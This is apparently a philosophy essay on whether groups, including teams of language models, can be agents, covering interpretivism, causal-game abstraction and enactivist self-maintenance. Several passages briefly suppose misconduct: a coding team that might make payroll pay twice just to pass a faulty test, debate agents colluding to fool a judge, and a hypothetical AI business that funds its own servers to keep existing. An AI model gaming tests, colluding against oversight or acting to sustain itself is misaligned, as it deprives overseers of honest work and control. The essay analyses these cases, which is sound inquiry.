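The defender replies that we can often predict an organization while knowing nothing about the people in it. This is weak, because an analyst who has never heard of a single Ford manager may still be relying on assumptions about managers in general. A better test is a case where treating the group as an agent gives a different prediction from reasoning about its members. The panel of three software reviewers described earlier is such a case when it votes on the premises. Two of the reviewers oppose the release,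 so asking each of them about it would lead us to expect a refusal. We correctly predict that the panel will release the update if we ascribe to it its two findings and the firm's rule. An objector who also considers the voting procedure will get this right too, but only by learning how every reviewer votes on each premise.

Moen argues that the opposite is true in other cases, because members may misreport their judgments on the premises, as Reviewer B could. In his example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two of them don't want the party to support cuts in emissions. To make sure it doesn't, these two vote against the claim about warming, so the party denies something that every member believes. From the intentional stance, we would expect the party to accept what the evidence overwhelmingly supports. We can predict the denial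 only by considering the members and their motives. Moen concludes that talk of group agency is redundant unless members vote truthfully, and he doubts that real groups can give their members reason to do so consistently.

This shows that the intentional stance can fail, but not that it fails often enough to matter. The party has one false belief, and individual people deny inconvenient facts too. Moen replies that a person, unlike the party, doesn't contain smaller agents casting dishonest votes. It isn't clear why this difference should matter to an interpretivist, who judges agency by the pattern in the party's conduct. If the party makes speeches against climate science and cuts research budgets, its denial helps predict its conduct much as a person's would. The problem would be serious if strategic voting changed the party's answers from meeting to meeting, so that no set of beliefs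 fitted them for long. Moen's example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real parties.

The member-tracking objection also has a limit. Moen takes Dennett to justify the intentional stance only where no other strategy has the same predictive power. If that meant no other strategy could succeed even in principle, the Martians' ability to predict the stockbroker without the stance would prove that the stockbroker has no beliefs. So predicting a group from complete knowledge of its members wouldn't show that the group isn't an agent. That depends on whether the group-level description captures something that the member-by-member account contains only as separate details.

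### Same behaviour, different insides

Two systems might behave alike even if only one has a mind. Strohmaier retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a human body has a radio receiver instead of a brain, and a computer on Mars controls its every movement. We could predict this body's behavior as well as any ordinary person's, yet it seems to be only a puppet.

*Instrumentalism 2*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, summarizes a case of Dennett's that an interpretivist could use in reply. Mary is a person, Ruth is a copy of her design, and Sally has a different design that produces the same behaviour. Dennett treats all three as the same intentional system, because a shared pattern of behaviour doesn't require a shared pattern in the brain. The interpretivist could add that we have drawn the marionette's boundary in the wrong place, since the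 body and the computer on Mars together form a system that perceives, plans and acts. But a functionalist, who thinks a belief requires an inner state with the right causes and effects, will still want to know how that computer works.

Strohmaier argues that groups make this problem worse for interpretivists. A philosophy department draws five names from an urn for its teaching committee, puts them back, and then draws the same five for its public engagement committee. Later, everyone in the department receives an unsigned email inviting them to the pub. Only one of the committees decided to send it, but the same five people did the same things on behalf of both, so their outward behaviour doesn't reveal which.

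The interpretivist can answer that the committees differ in their dispositions, since the one responsible would admit it if asked. Strohmaier therefore changes the case so that each committee can end itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint session, a member announces that a coin toss will settle whether each committee intends to end itself or the other. The coin lands and both committees cease to exist. Nobody could have found out beforehand what they would intend, and afterwards there is no committee left to ask. But the five people know what each committee intended, because they were there.

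The example works only if talk within a meeting doesn't count as the group's behaviour. Strohmaier stipulates that behaviour is outward only when it involves something outside the group, and argues that without such a limit interpretivism would hardly differ from functionalism. An interpretivist could accept that consequence. It would be odd to ignore a committee's minutes, which are much easier to read than a person's neurons. The two views would then disagree only about systems that differ internally but would behave alike in every possible situation, and such systems are rare in practice.

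#### The same question about language models

On 22 May 2026, the Montreal-based AI research consortium IVADO held a symposium for philosophers and AI researchers. One panel discussed whether outward behaviour is enough to make an artificial system an agent or whether we also need access to its internal states and mechanisms. The panel's question ended, "What about collective agents?"

The speakers disagreed about agency in individual AI systems. According to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She sees them as statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text, and argued that their resemblance to agents is no evidence that they have the capacities underlying agency. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, treated agency as a matter of observable features, such as long-term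 planning and flexible behaviour, and thought this was enough for many purposes in safety and governance.

An interpretivist would answer Hattiangadi that how a model produces its text matters only if it affects what the model would do. If a model's apparent beliefs change with the wording of a question, or it stops pursuing its apparent goal whenever a task looks unfamiliar, predictions based on those beliefs and goals will fail. The interpretivist will then agree with her that the model lacks them. The two would still disagree about a model whose apparent beliefs and goals stayed the same through every such change.

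Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people use AI at work, rejected both options in the panel's question. She argued that natural beings have purposes of their own, while artefacts get theirs from whoever makes or uses them, so neither its performance nor its internal workings would make an AI system an agent. Applied to collectives, her argument would also exclude companies and courts, because founders and legislators give them their purposes. Someone who calls a court an agent therefore can't use that argument alone to deny that a team of AI systems is one. Facal records no answer from the panel about collectives, and the discussion turned to human oversight of AI.

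### What a successful prediction must include

These exchanges suggest a stronger predictive test. Describing a group as an agent should predict its behaviour better than rival descriptions do, or about as well with much less information. The lectern fails this test because "it will stay where it is" is shorter and just as accurate.

The description should also keep predicting behavior when conditions change, as it does for Pettit's tidying robot. An observer who learns how a system works can often guess what it would do in new conditions, so even an interpretivist has a reason to examine its internal workings.

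A description in terms of goals should also allow for mistakes. Dennett compares two ways of transmitting a misspelt manuscript. One could send it letter by letter, errors included, or correct it as a copy-editor does, by treating the misspellings as noise. When we say that a company made a mistake, we treat its action like a misspelling, as a failed attempt to do something else. This is informative only if we settled beforehand what the company was trying to do. An observer who revises the goal after every failure will never be wrong, but will be describing the company the way we described the lectern.

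### A coding team whose tests change

Suppose a firm uses five language models to maintain its payroll program. A planner divides up the work, programmers A and B write the code, a tester runs the firm's tests and reports any failures, and a reviewer approves changes that follow the style guide. After watching the team finish fifty jobs with every test passing, an observer says that its goal is to pass the tests.

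The fifty successes are weak evidence that the group is an agent, because routine jobs would end the same way if each model merely followed its own instructions. To tell the two descriptions apart, the observer has to change the tests or circumstances so that they lead to different predictions.

| Change | If the team has one goal | If there are only five separate models |
|---|---|---|
| New tests limit the memory that the whole program may use | The models divide the work differently, and the reviewer accepts departures from the style guide that save memory | A and B each trim their own files, the reviewer rejects the changes, and the cycle repeats |
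| A loses access to a file that it usually repairs | Another model repairs the file or finds a way around it | The failure stays on A's list |
| A's fix breaks the tests assigned to B, and B's fix breaks those assigned to A | One of them gives up a fix that served its own tests | They keep undoing each other's work |

The conflict between A and B matters most. All five models might have been told to get the tests to pass, in which case they would converge because each had its own copy of the goal, like people running to the same shelter in the rain. Separate copies of the goal make it harder to explain why one programmer is willing to give up a fix for the sake of the whole set of tests.

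The observer should also find out where the adjustments come from. If the planner produces every adjustment and the other four models only follow its instructions, the goal may be the planner's alone, just as the aims of a company run by one spokesperson may be that person's. To check this, the observer could give the planner an out-of-date copy of the tests. If the other models detect the mismatch and correct the planner, the goal doesn't depend on the planner.

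How a team responds to its mistakes is further evidence of whether it has a goal. Suppose the tester misreads a report and announces that everything has passed, so the team stops work. An observer who attributes a single goal to the team will say that it has a false belief, and will predict that it will start again once somebody shows it the real results. If it does nothing because no model has instructions for handling a corrected report, that counts against attributing the goal to the team.

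A deliberately faulty test would help to show which goal the team has. If the test requires the program to pay an employee twice, a team that wants only to pass the tests will make the program do so, while a team that wants a working payroll will object. A group agent could respond either way.

Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose the observer tries twenty changes. Describing the team as having one goal takes a sentence and predicts the outcome sixteen times. Describing it as five separate models predicts the outcome nineteen times, but requires all their instructions and the order in which they exchange messages. A manager who wants to know whether the payroll will be ready on Friday will prefer the shorter description, and an engineer trying to find out why the team got stuck will prefer the longer one.

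Both patterns may be real by Dennett's criterion, since each may describe what the models did more briefly than the full record does. But if a group counts as an agent only when no description of its members predicts its behavior better, this group is not an agent, because describing the five models separately gives better predictions. Interpretivists therefore have to say how much less accurate a simpler description can be and still justify treating the group as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* addresses this problem formally, through the conditions under which a simple game with the group as a player can stand in for a detailed game played by its members.

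## Can the predictive test be made exact?

In late 2024 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit complained in *Hierarchical Agency* that nobody had a good mathematics for agents made of other agents. He compared this with the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood part of the subject and few people expected mathematics to help. Like Tollefsen, he uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide whether a collective is an agent. He wants a formalism that treats a group and its members as the same type of object, gives both something like goals, and can describe conflicts between the two levels, such as a company gaining agency at its employees' expense.

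A reviewer of Kulveit's post sketched a toy model in which two people each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. With suitable preferences, both choosing heads could be the pair's single best choice. If both flip, the four possible results are equally likely. No preferences make this the pair's only best choice, because choosing at least one of those results directly must be at least as good. Each person may still have a reason to flip, such as staying unpredictable to the other, so both can act with a purpose although the pair does not.

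In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond offer a much more general test. It compares a detailed causal model of the members with a simple one in which the group is a single player.

### Agents in a causal game

Both models are based on causal games, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced to combine game theory with the study of cause and effect. A causal game consists of variables joined by arrows that show direct influence. Some variables depend on chance, some are payoffs, and some are decisions, which have no probabilities until an agent chooses a rule for making them.

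*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it sets off to the left, the probability is 0.3.

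Each variable also has a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on the ones that influence it. The mechanisms here are the chance of slipping, the chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mouse's decision rule. Suppose someone changes the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse has time to learn of the change. Going left now succeeds with probability 0.7, so a mouse that wants cheese will change its rule. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, doesn't test whether the mouse would adapt, because it doesn't know the cheese has moved.

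Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps the same policy, so it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together could be an agent, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room.

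*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* makes this relative to a utility, a function U that gives every outcome a number. Let s be a decision rule and c a context, meaning a setting of all the other mechanisms. The rule is a best response if no alternative rule s′ has a higher expected utility in that context:

E[U; s, c] ≥ E[U; s′, c] for every s′.

A decision-maker is an agent with utility U if it chooses a best response in every context. Other standards of rationality can replace best response in this definition.

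As it stands, this test counts far too many things as agents. If U gives every outcome the same number, every behaviour is a best response, so even a stone counts as an agent indifferent to all outcomes. The paper therefore defines a non-trivial agent as one whose rule differs between at least two contexts. That excludes the stone but, read literally, still allows constant utilities. A door that sticks more often in damp climates behaves differently in different contexts, so it still passes if its utility is constant. Anyone who uses the test therefore also has to require a utility that some possible behaviour would fail to maximize.

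### When one player can stand in for many

Two translations connect the detailed model with the simple one. The first, τ, converts outcomes. For the payroll team described earlier, it might convert the files that the separate models wrote into one finished program. The second, ω, converts interventions on mechanisms, such as a change in the tests that the separate models have to pass, into a change in what the team as a whole has to achieve. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

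P(τ(V); y) = P′(V′; ω(y))

for every intervention y that ω covers. V stands for the variables of the detailed model, V′ for those of the simple one, and P and P′ for the probabilities in each. To get the left side, we intervene on the members, let them respond and translate the result. To get the right side, we translate the intervention first and let the single player respond. Both routes must lead to the same probabilities, and they must also agree when nobody intervenes at all. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the simple model also has a counterpart among the members.

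Members who share a goal can fail this test. Suppose two programming agents each choose between an old and a new file format. Each receives 1 if both choose the old format, 2 if both choose the new one, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are using the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they can keep using it indefinitely. A single player who controlled both choices would always pick the new format. The detailed model, which treats the agents separately, therefore has two equilibria (combinations of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own), while the simple model, which treats them as one player, has one.

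The pair passes if each member instead assumes that the other will adapt. Both then pick the new format, as the single-player model predicts. So whether two agents with the same goal form a further agent can depend on how they expect each other to respond.

### The actor and the critic

Members can also form an agent with a goal that none of them has. The paper's example is actor-critic learning, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Formally, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic loses more utility the further that prediction is from the actual reward. Neither has the reward as its utility.

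Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded with tips and can take the main road or a back lane. It arrives on time with probability 0.2 by the road and 0.7 by the lane. The customer tips with probability 0.9 if it is on time and 0.1 if it is late. The critic predicts a tip with probability 0.26 by the road and 0.66 by the lane, so the actor takes the lane. Now suppose the next customer likes to sleep in, and tips with probability 0.1 if the robot is on time and 0.9 if it is late. The critic's predictions become 0.74 for the road and 0.34 for the lane, so the actor takes the road.

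We could have predicted both choices by treating the robot as one agent that wants tips. The paper proves that this works for every setting of the probabilities: a model with one player who maximizes reward is a strong abstraction of the model with an actor and a critic.

This solves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues credit to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. If a modeller treats the critic as the only agent, a standard method for reading incentives off such diagrams implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward, which is plainly wrong. Kenton and colleagues proposed the simpler single-agent diagram as an accurate alternative but did not prove that it was accurate.

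The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are correct for both actions. The critic loses utility only through its prediction for the action the actor takes, so it isn't penalized for a wrong prediction about the other one. Without the assumption, the robot could always take the road while the critic rated the lane at 0.1. Neither part could gain utility by changing its own choice, yet the robot would miss most of the tips. In practice, a learning program needs some reason to try the lane.

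The single-player model also has no critic, so it can represent changes to the roads, the tips and the chosen action, but not tampering with the critic's predictions. An engineer worried about such tampering would have to go back to the detailed model.

### Fixed parts do not add up to an agent

For safety purposes, it would help to be able to prove that some collection of systems is not an agent. Proposition 16 of the paper is a first result of this kind. It assumes that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and it makes two further assumptions:

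- Every member whose decision rule goes into the group's rule has an independent mechanism, which means that its rule stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
- The translation τ never merges different inputs to the group's decision into one.

If no member would change its policy when the consequences of its actions changed, the group wouldn't either, so the group is at most a trivial agent.

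The assumption about inputs is needed because treating different inputs as the same can make a fixed rule look flexible. For example, suppose a guard always opens the gate to residents and never to visitors. If the simple model records only that a person arrived, the guard will seem to become more lenient whenever the share of residents among arrivals rises.

The moderation bots mentioned earlier together shift users' political views. If each bot applied a fixed filter regardless of its effects, the proposition implies that this shift would not make them an agent. If the operator kept retraining them on engagement, the proposition would not settle whether it did.

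Language models are harder to classify. A deployed model's weights usually stay the same from one job to the next. If the input includes everything the model reads, its rule stays the same too, and the first assumption holds. But if the model keeps notes on past jobs and we count them as part of its rule, the rule can change between jobs and the assumption fails. The mathematics does not determine whether the notes are input or part of the rule.

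### Countries that vote on pollution

The paper also tests the idea on simulated countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. For example, suppose a country has three citizens, and each gets utility aq − q² from a pollution level q. This utility is highest at q = a/2, so citizens whose values of a are 2, 4 and 6 prefer pollution levels of 1, 2 and 3.

If the country maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities, it maximizes 12q − 3q² and chooses q = 2. If a tax then lowers the third citizen's a from 6 to 4, the sum becomes 10q − 3q² and the country chooses q = 5/3. A single agent would respond the same way if it had come to value pollution slightly less.

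If the country adopts the median of the favourite levels, it also starts at 2. After the tax the favourites are 1, 2 and 2, so the median is still 2. The country again behaves like a single agent, but one unaffected by the tax.

The country could also draw a citizen at random and do as that person wishes. Before the tax, it pollutes at 1, 2 or 3, each with probability one third. After the tax, it pollutes at 1 with probability one third and at 2 with probability two thirds. The average falls from 2 to 5/3, as it did when the country maximized the sum, so anyone who saw only long-run averages could mistake the lottery for a single agent. But an agent with one fixed optimum would choose the same level every time. Assuming that the country is indifferent between the three levels would allow for the variation, but wouldn't let us predict how often it would choose each level.

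The simulation had five countries and 1,000 citizens. Citizens also disliked the world's total pollution, so each country's choice affected the others. The researchers lowered citizens' appetite for pollution by varying amounts and calculated the resulting equilibrium. They then trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the utilities of five single players. The table compares the errors of the resulting predictions with those of a baseline that always predicts no change in pollution.

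| Voting method | Error of the single-player model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, citizens report their utilities, the country maximizes the total, and payments remove the motive for misreporting that worried Moen. The paper concedes that this method is unrealistic. A sum of utilities like these has the same mathematical form as each one, so the single-player model was bound to be exact, and the remaining error comes from training. The median result is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed in advance.

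Under the random dictator rule, treating the countries as agents gave worse predictions than assuming nothing had changed. Both errors are large, partly because no one can predict whom a lottery will pick.

### Combining members by pooling

Random dictators also do badly in a rival formalism. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. Combining distributions gives another distribution, so the group and its members are the same type of object, as Kulveit wanted. A member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the member assigns to it. They ask whether every member can be better off inside the group than alone.

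Suppose two members both give plan A a probability of 0.90. The first gives plan B 0.07 and plan C 0.03, and the second gives B 0.03 and C 0.07. Linear pooling averages their probabilities to get 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, which leaves both members worse off in expectation. Logarithmic pooling multiplies their probabilities for each plan, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about 0.908, 0.046 and 0.046. This leaves both members slightly better off, because the group favours their shared first choice more strongly than either member did.

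Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another. They explain that linear pooling amounts to choosing a dictator at random, and the other members may hate the dictator's preferences. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes.

The criterion is better for judging whether a group will hold together than whether it is an agent. A company that makes its staff miserable may still pursue its goals very consistently.

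### How much work the translation does

The voting results are weaker evidence of agency than they appear in the table, because the translation gives us so much freedom in choosing the country's utility. Suppose the three-citizen country raises pollution from 2 to 3 when the tax makes its third citizen want less pollution. If we can choose a new utility for the country after each intervention, we can say that it first maximized 4q − q² and now maximizes 6q − q². Both predictions are perfect, but we learn nothing by calling the country an agent.

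The simulation allows the same move. In the single-player model, a country's pollution is q = α/2 − δQ, where Q is the world total, α reflects the country's appetite for pollution and δ its concern about the total. The researchers estimated δ separately and let the network supply α. But whatever a country does, setting α to 2(q + δQ) makes the equation true. The network also received the changes to all 1,000 citizens, including those of other countries. A low error therefore shows that a network can learn how pollution depends on these changes. To show that the countries pursue goals, one would have to restrict the translation beforehand, for instance by requiring that a country never comes to want more pollution because its citizens want less.

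The paper places almost no general restrictions on ω and leaves them to be settled case by case. Research that uses causal abstraction to interpret neural networks shows how much depends on these restrictions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They even matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task, with 100 per cent accuracy under intervention.

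Keeping the translation simple helps but isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but influences nothing. A simple translation can tie this neuron to whatever makes the model write "are" instead of "is". Interventions then make it look as though the model uses plural verbs for women, which it never does. They found such false features in real models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition.

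Neither of these studies concerns groups, but an observer of a company could make the same mistake. Suppose a report on competitors' prices sits unread on a server. To test what the company does when it "learns that a rival is cheaper", the observer alters the report and also tells the managers to cut prices. The company will then seem to respond to its rivals, even though nobody has read the report. To test whether the report affects what the company does, the observer has to change only the report.

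The choice of interventions also matters. The simulation changed only how much citizens wanted to pollute. It did not block a policy that a country had been relying on or give the country false information, the kinds of change that Pettit's tidying robot and the payroll team had to cope with. A country might score well on one set of changes and badly on the other, whether or not such scores measure degrees of agency.

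### Same match, different insides

Even a perfect match under well-chosen interventions would not show how the group produces its behaviour. If the third citizen in the small example always decides, the country chooses q = 3 and responds to every tax as a single agent would, so it passes the test just as the country that maximizes the sum does. Pettit would suspect that a country run by the third citizen is only one person whose decisions the others carry out. The paper takes a behavioural view and deliberately sets such differences aside. An observer who cares about them can intervene on the citizens one at a time, and will find that taxing the first two does not affect what the country chooses.

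List and Pettit's representational states have no separate place in the basic account either. A best response depends on how the other mechanisms actually are, so a group that misjudges its situation counts as failing to respond, whereas List and Pettit would say it acted sensibly on a false belief. The paper suggests looser standards of rationality for learning agents that are only approximately rational, and such standards could allow for these errors. Its models also describe equilibria, so they don't cover agents that keep changing their strategies in response to one another and never settle.

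An appendix to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* discusses how one might apply the paper's account to language-model agents, though the paper reports no experiment on them. The main example is debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Debate relies on the two systems being real opponents, because if they colluded, they might together pursue some goal other than informing the judge. To test for collusion, an experimenter could change how the judge awards points and check whether the pair adjusts as colluders with a particular goal would, or as honest opponents would.

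## Must a group agent maintain itself and have goals of its own?

A causal game can show that a group behaves like a single player, but only after a modeller has decided which variables belong to the group and what goals it might have. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argued in *Defining Agency* (2009) that a real agent determines both for itself. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which explains minds by starting from how living bodies maintain themselves. If they are right, a collective that somebody else defines, directs and keeps running is not an agent, even if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well.

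### Three conditions and a bacterium

They compared definitions of "agent" from robotics, AI and biology and found that the definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this they derived three conditions for agency. Each is necessary, and they think the three together are sufficient.

The first condition is individuality, which requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings and from other systems. A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A bacterium, by contrast, distinguishes itself, because its metabolism produces the membrane that holds together the chemicals the metabolism needs to continue. The argument for the condition is that it avoids an infinite regress. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer would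 also be an agent, whose boundary would depend on another observer, and so on.

Interactional asymmetry, the second condition, requires that a system itself regulates its exchanges with its environment and is not merely pushed about. This is hard to make precise. We might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. We might instead measure which side influences the other more, but a person diving into the sea moves almost exactly like a person falling off the same cliff. Barandiaran and his co-authors settle for a weaker idea, which they express roughly like this:

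dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and its environment affect each other. In the third, which holds only some of the time, the agent's state changes p, a condition that shapes how the two affect each other. The diver's leg muscles change p when they push her off the rock, and gravity then pulls her down. According to the paper, though, modellers have some choice about what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable.

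The third condition, normativity, is that a system's activity can succeed or fail by the system's own standard, not just by one that a designer or observer applies. A bacterium that swims away from sugar fails in this sense because it needs sugar to keep its metabolism going, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

The paper uses several cases to show how the conditions come apart:

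| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the result benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | yes | no | yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | yes | yes | yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a living thing, such as a bacterium, has this kind of agency, at least if it has to regulate its interactions with its environment. But they don't think life is necessary, since habits or social customs might also form networks that keep themselves going.

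### When activities sustain one another

In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) applies the first condition to groups. He thinks a group is an individual if it has operational closure, which means that each of its processes depends on others in the same system. For example, process A might sustain B, B sustain C, and C sustain A. A plant's roots, stem and leaves sustain one another in this way. The plant also needs the sun but does not sustain it, so the sun is part of the plant's environment.

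Enactivists usually also require precariousness, meaning that a process stops or runs down when the others no longer sustain it. They add this requirement to rule out crystals. Chemical interactions produce a crystal with a clear, lasting boundary, so it seems to qualify as operationally closed, but once formed it doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence. Lewis-Martin expects that all real agents are precarious, but he could accept that a crystal is an individual, since it would still fail the other two conditions for agency.

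A candle flame is a harder case than a crystal because it helps to sustain itself. Its heat vaporizes the wax and the burning vapour produces the heat, so the flame goes out if either process stops. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) mentions flames and hurricanes as unities that interact with their environment but that nobody would call agents. The flame lacks adaptivity, which Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote *Defining Agency*, had made a separate requirement. An adaptive system changes what it does in response to signs that it is heading for breakdown. A flame that is running out of wax keeps burning in the same way until it goes out.

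### John and Jane paint houses

In an example from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, John and Jane jointly intend to paint their house. Tuomela counts the pair as a group agent. Lewis-Martin disagrees, because if John hurts himself, Jane can carry on painting. John's activity doesn't sustain hers, so the two do not form an operationally closed system.

Suppose they start a painting firm instead. John finds the jobs, gives the quotes and arranges the dates, and Jane paints. If John stops, Jane soon has nothing to paint, and if Jane stops, nobody does the jobs John books and no money comes in. Either way the firm fails unless it finds a replacement, which it can do because it needs somebody in each role, not John or Jane in particular. Lewis-Martin thinks that this firm may be a group agent, and that it would more clearly be one if it had hired enough people to continue without its founders.

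Then John quits, and Jane takes over the bookings as well as the painting. The same processes still sustain one another, since the bookings lead to painting and the painting brings in the money for more bookings, but one person now performs them all. On Lewis-Martin's view, the group agent has disintegrated, leaving Jane as a single agent who earns money from several skills.

Lewis-Martin's verdict on the first stage depends on the job. If the house had a high gable, and Jane couldn't climb the ladder without John to hold it, her painting would depend on his help. Lewis-Martin would then probably have to call them a group agent for as long as the ladder was up. Pettit denied that strangers who form a human chain to reach a swimmer are a group agent, but Lewis-Martin says they are one until the rescue is over, because the chain breaks if somebody in the middle gives way. By this reasoning,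 two people carrying a piano downstairs are a group agent too.

The chain also fits the third condition poorly. Barandiaran and his colleagues derive a system's norms from what it needs to continue existing. The chain's goal of saving the swimmer comes from the rescuers rather than from any such need, and the chain ends when it succeeds. The painting firm fits the theory better, because a firm that keeps losing money will close.

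### Commitment, acceptance and machines

Lewis-Martin thinks his account identifies a group's parts better than rival accounts do. He criticizes Rovane's view that a commitment to rational unity makes a group an agent. He objects that this view makes mental capacities a requirement for agency, although plants and bacteria act without any. He suspects her of the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are causally connected. In human beings, thinking is closely connected with acting, but it may not be part of what acting is. He also doubts that commitment can separate members from supporters. Someone who urges her friends to vote for a party is committed to its success, but that doesn't make her part of the party.

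Rovane could answer the first objection by saying that she means agents whom one can reason with and criticize for contradicting themselves. Plants aren't agents of that kind, so on this reading the two philosophers are partly talking about different things. She could answer the second by saying that a group's point of view includes only the considerations that enter its deliberation, and the supporter's chats with her friends play no part in deciding the manifesto. This is a good answer about the supporter, but it gives Rovane no obvious way to count the caretaker who keeps the party's offices open as part of the group. A theory based on sustaining processes can easily include the caretaker's work.

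Tuomela thinks group agency depends on collective acceptance, so John and Jane form a group agent because they and others take them to form one. In his view, a group accepts something as true only if its members collectively accept it for the group, as a view that serves the group's goals. Lewis-Martin replies that this requires far more knowledge and agreement than large organizations have. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, he argues that someone with a purpose can divide it into small tasks and give them to people who know nothing about the whole. Wages, rules and fear of failure will keep those people working whether or not they accept the purpose.

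Jonas added that one can make the tasks simple enough to give to machines, and Lewis-Martin accepts the consequence that there "need not even be members." Software already places a company's advertisements, and machines repair other machines. If a group is an individual because its processes sustain one another, it doesn't matter who or what performs them.

Tuomela could reply that only the people who decide for a company have to accept its aims, and that its software is a tool, like its lorries. This works for most companies today, but not for a company with no people left to accept its aims. Tuomela could then point out that such a company would still need money, contracts and property, which exist because people outside it accept them. Lewis-Martin would probably treat this outside acceptance like the sun, as something the system needs but doesn't contain.

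### A single language model

If a group can consist of machines, it matters whether the machines are already agents. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to language models and concludes that the models are not autonomous agents.

A model fails the individuality condition because engineers make it and keep it running, and its output contributes nothing to its existence. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which doesn't depend on any text being there. A model also fails the normativity condition, because its developers choose the measure of error that training reduces and a bad answer doesn't endanger the model.

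Language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model starts only when it receives a prompt, but each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it can steer itself to some extent. Barandiaran and Almendros say that memory, planning, tools and exchanges with other models increase this capacity, but they don't think these additions enable a model to meet the other two conditions.

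Part of their evidence is out of date. They observe that a model doesn't detect its mistakes unless someone prompts it to check, but a revised text also discusses newer "reasoning" models, which often have planning and self-evaluation built in. The verdict stayed the same, which is consistent with their argument, because a model that checks its work more carefully may still be applying a standard that its developers chose. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, also still traces agency to self-maintaining protocells, the simplest precursors of living cells.

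Barandiaran and Almendros grant that anyone who explains the mind as inference from representations will find it hard to deny that language models are agents. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the conditions for agency. Someone who accepts List and Pettit's functional conditions could agree with everything *Transforming Agency* reports about how the models work and still reject its conclusion that they are not agents.

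### An AI company that pays for its own computing

Could a collective of such models meet conditions that each model fails? Suppose four AI agents run a translation business. One finds customers, another translates, a third sends invoices, and the fourth uses the income to rent the servers that all four run on. If the money runs out, the hosting company deletes them. In a second case, the same four agents do the same work, but a human operator collects the income, pays for the servers and restarts any agent that crashes.

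In the self-funding version, sales lead to translations, translations to invoices, invoices to income, and income to the computing that makes further sales possible. If the invoices stop, everything else soon stops too. This version therefore has both operational closure and precariousness. In the other version, the operator breaks the loop, so the servers would stay on even if the invoicing agent failed for a year.

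The two versions do equally well on interactional asymmetry. Both can raise their prices, turn customers away or move to another host, and a customer who exchanged messages with them would notice no difference.

The two systems also differ on normativity. Suppose the business earns 800 dollars a month and its monthly server costs rise from 600 dollars to 1,000. The self-funding system has to earn more or spend less, or it will cease to exist. For the other system, the operator bears the monthly loss of 200 dollars. *Defining Agency* requires that an agent "benefit" or "suffer" from what it does, in a way that affects whether it can continue. Only the self-funding system meets this requirement.

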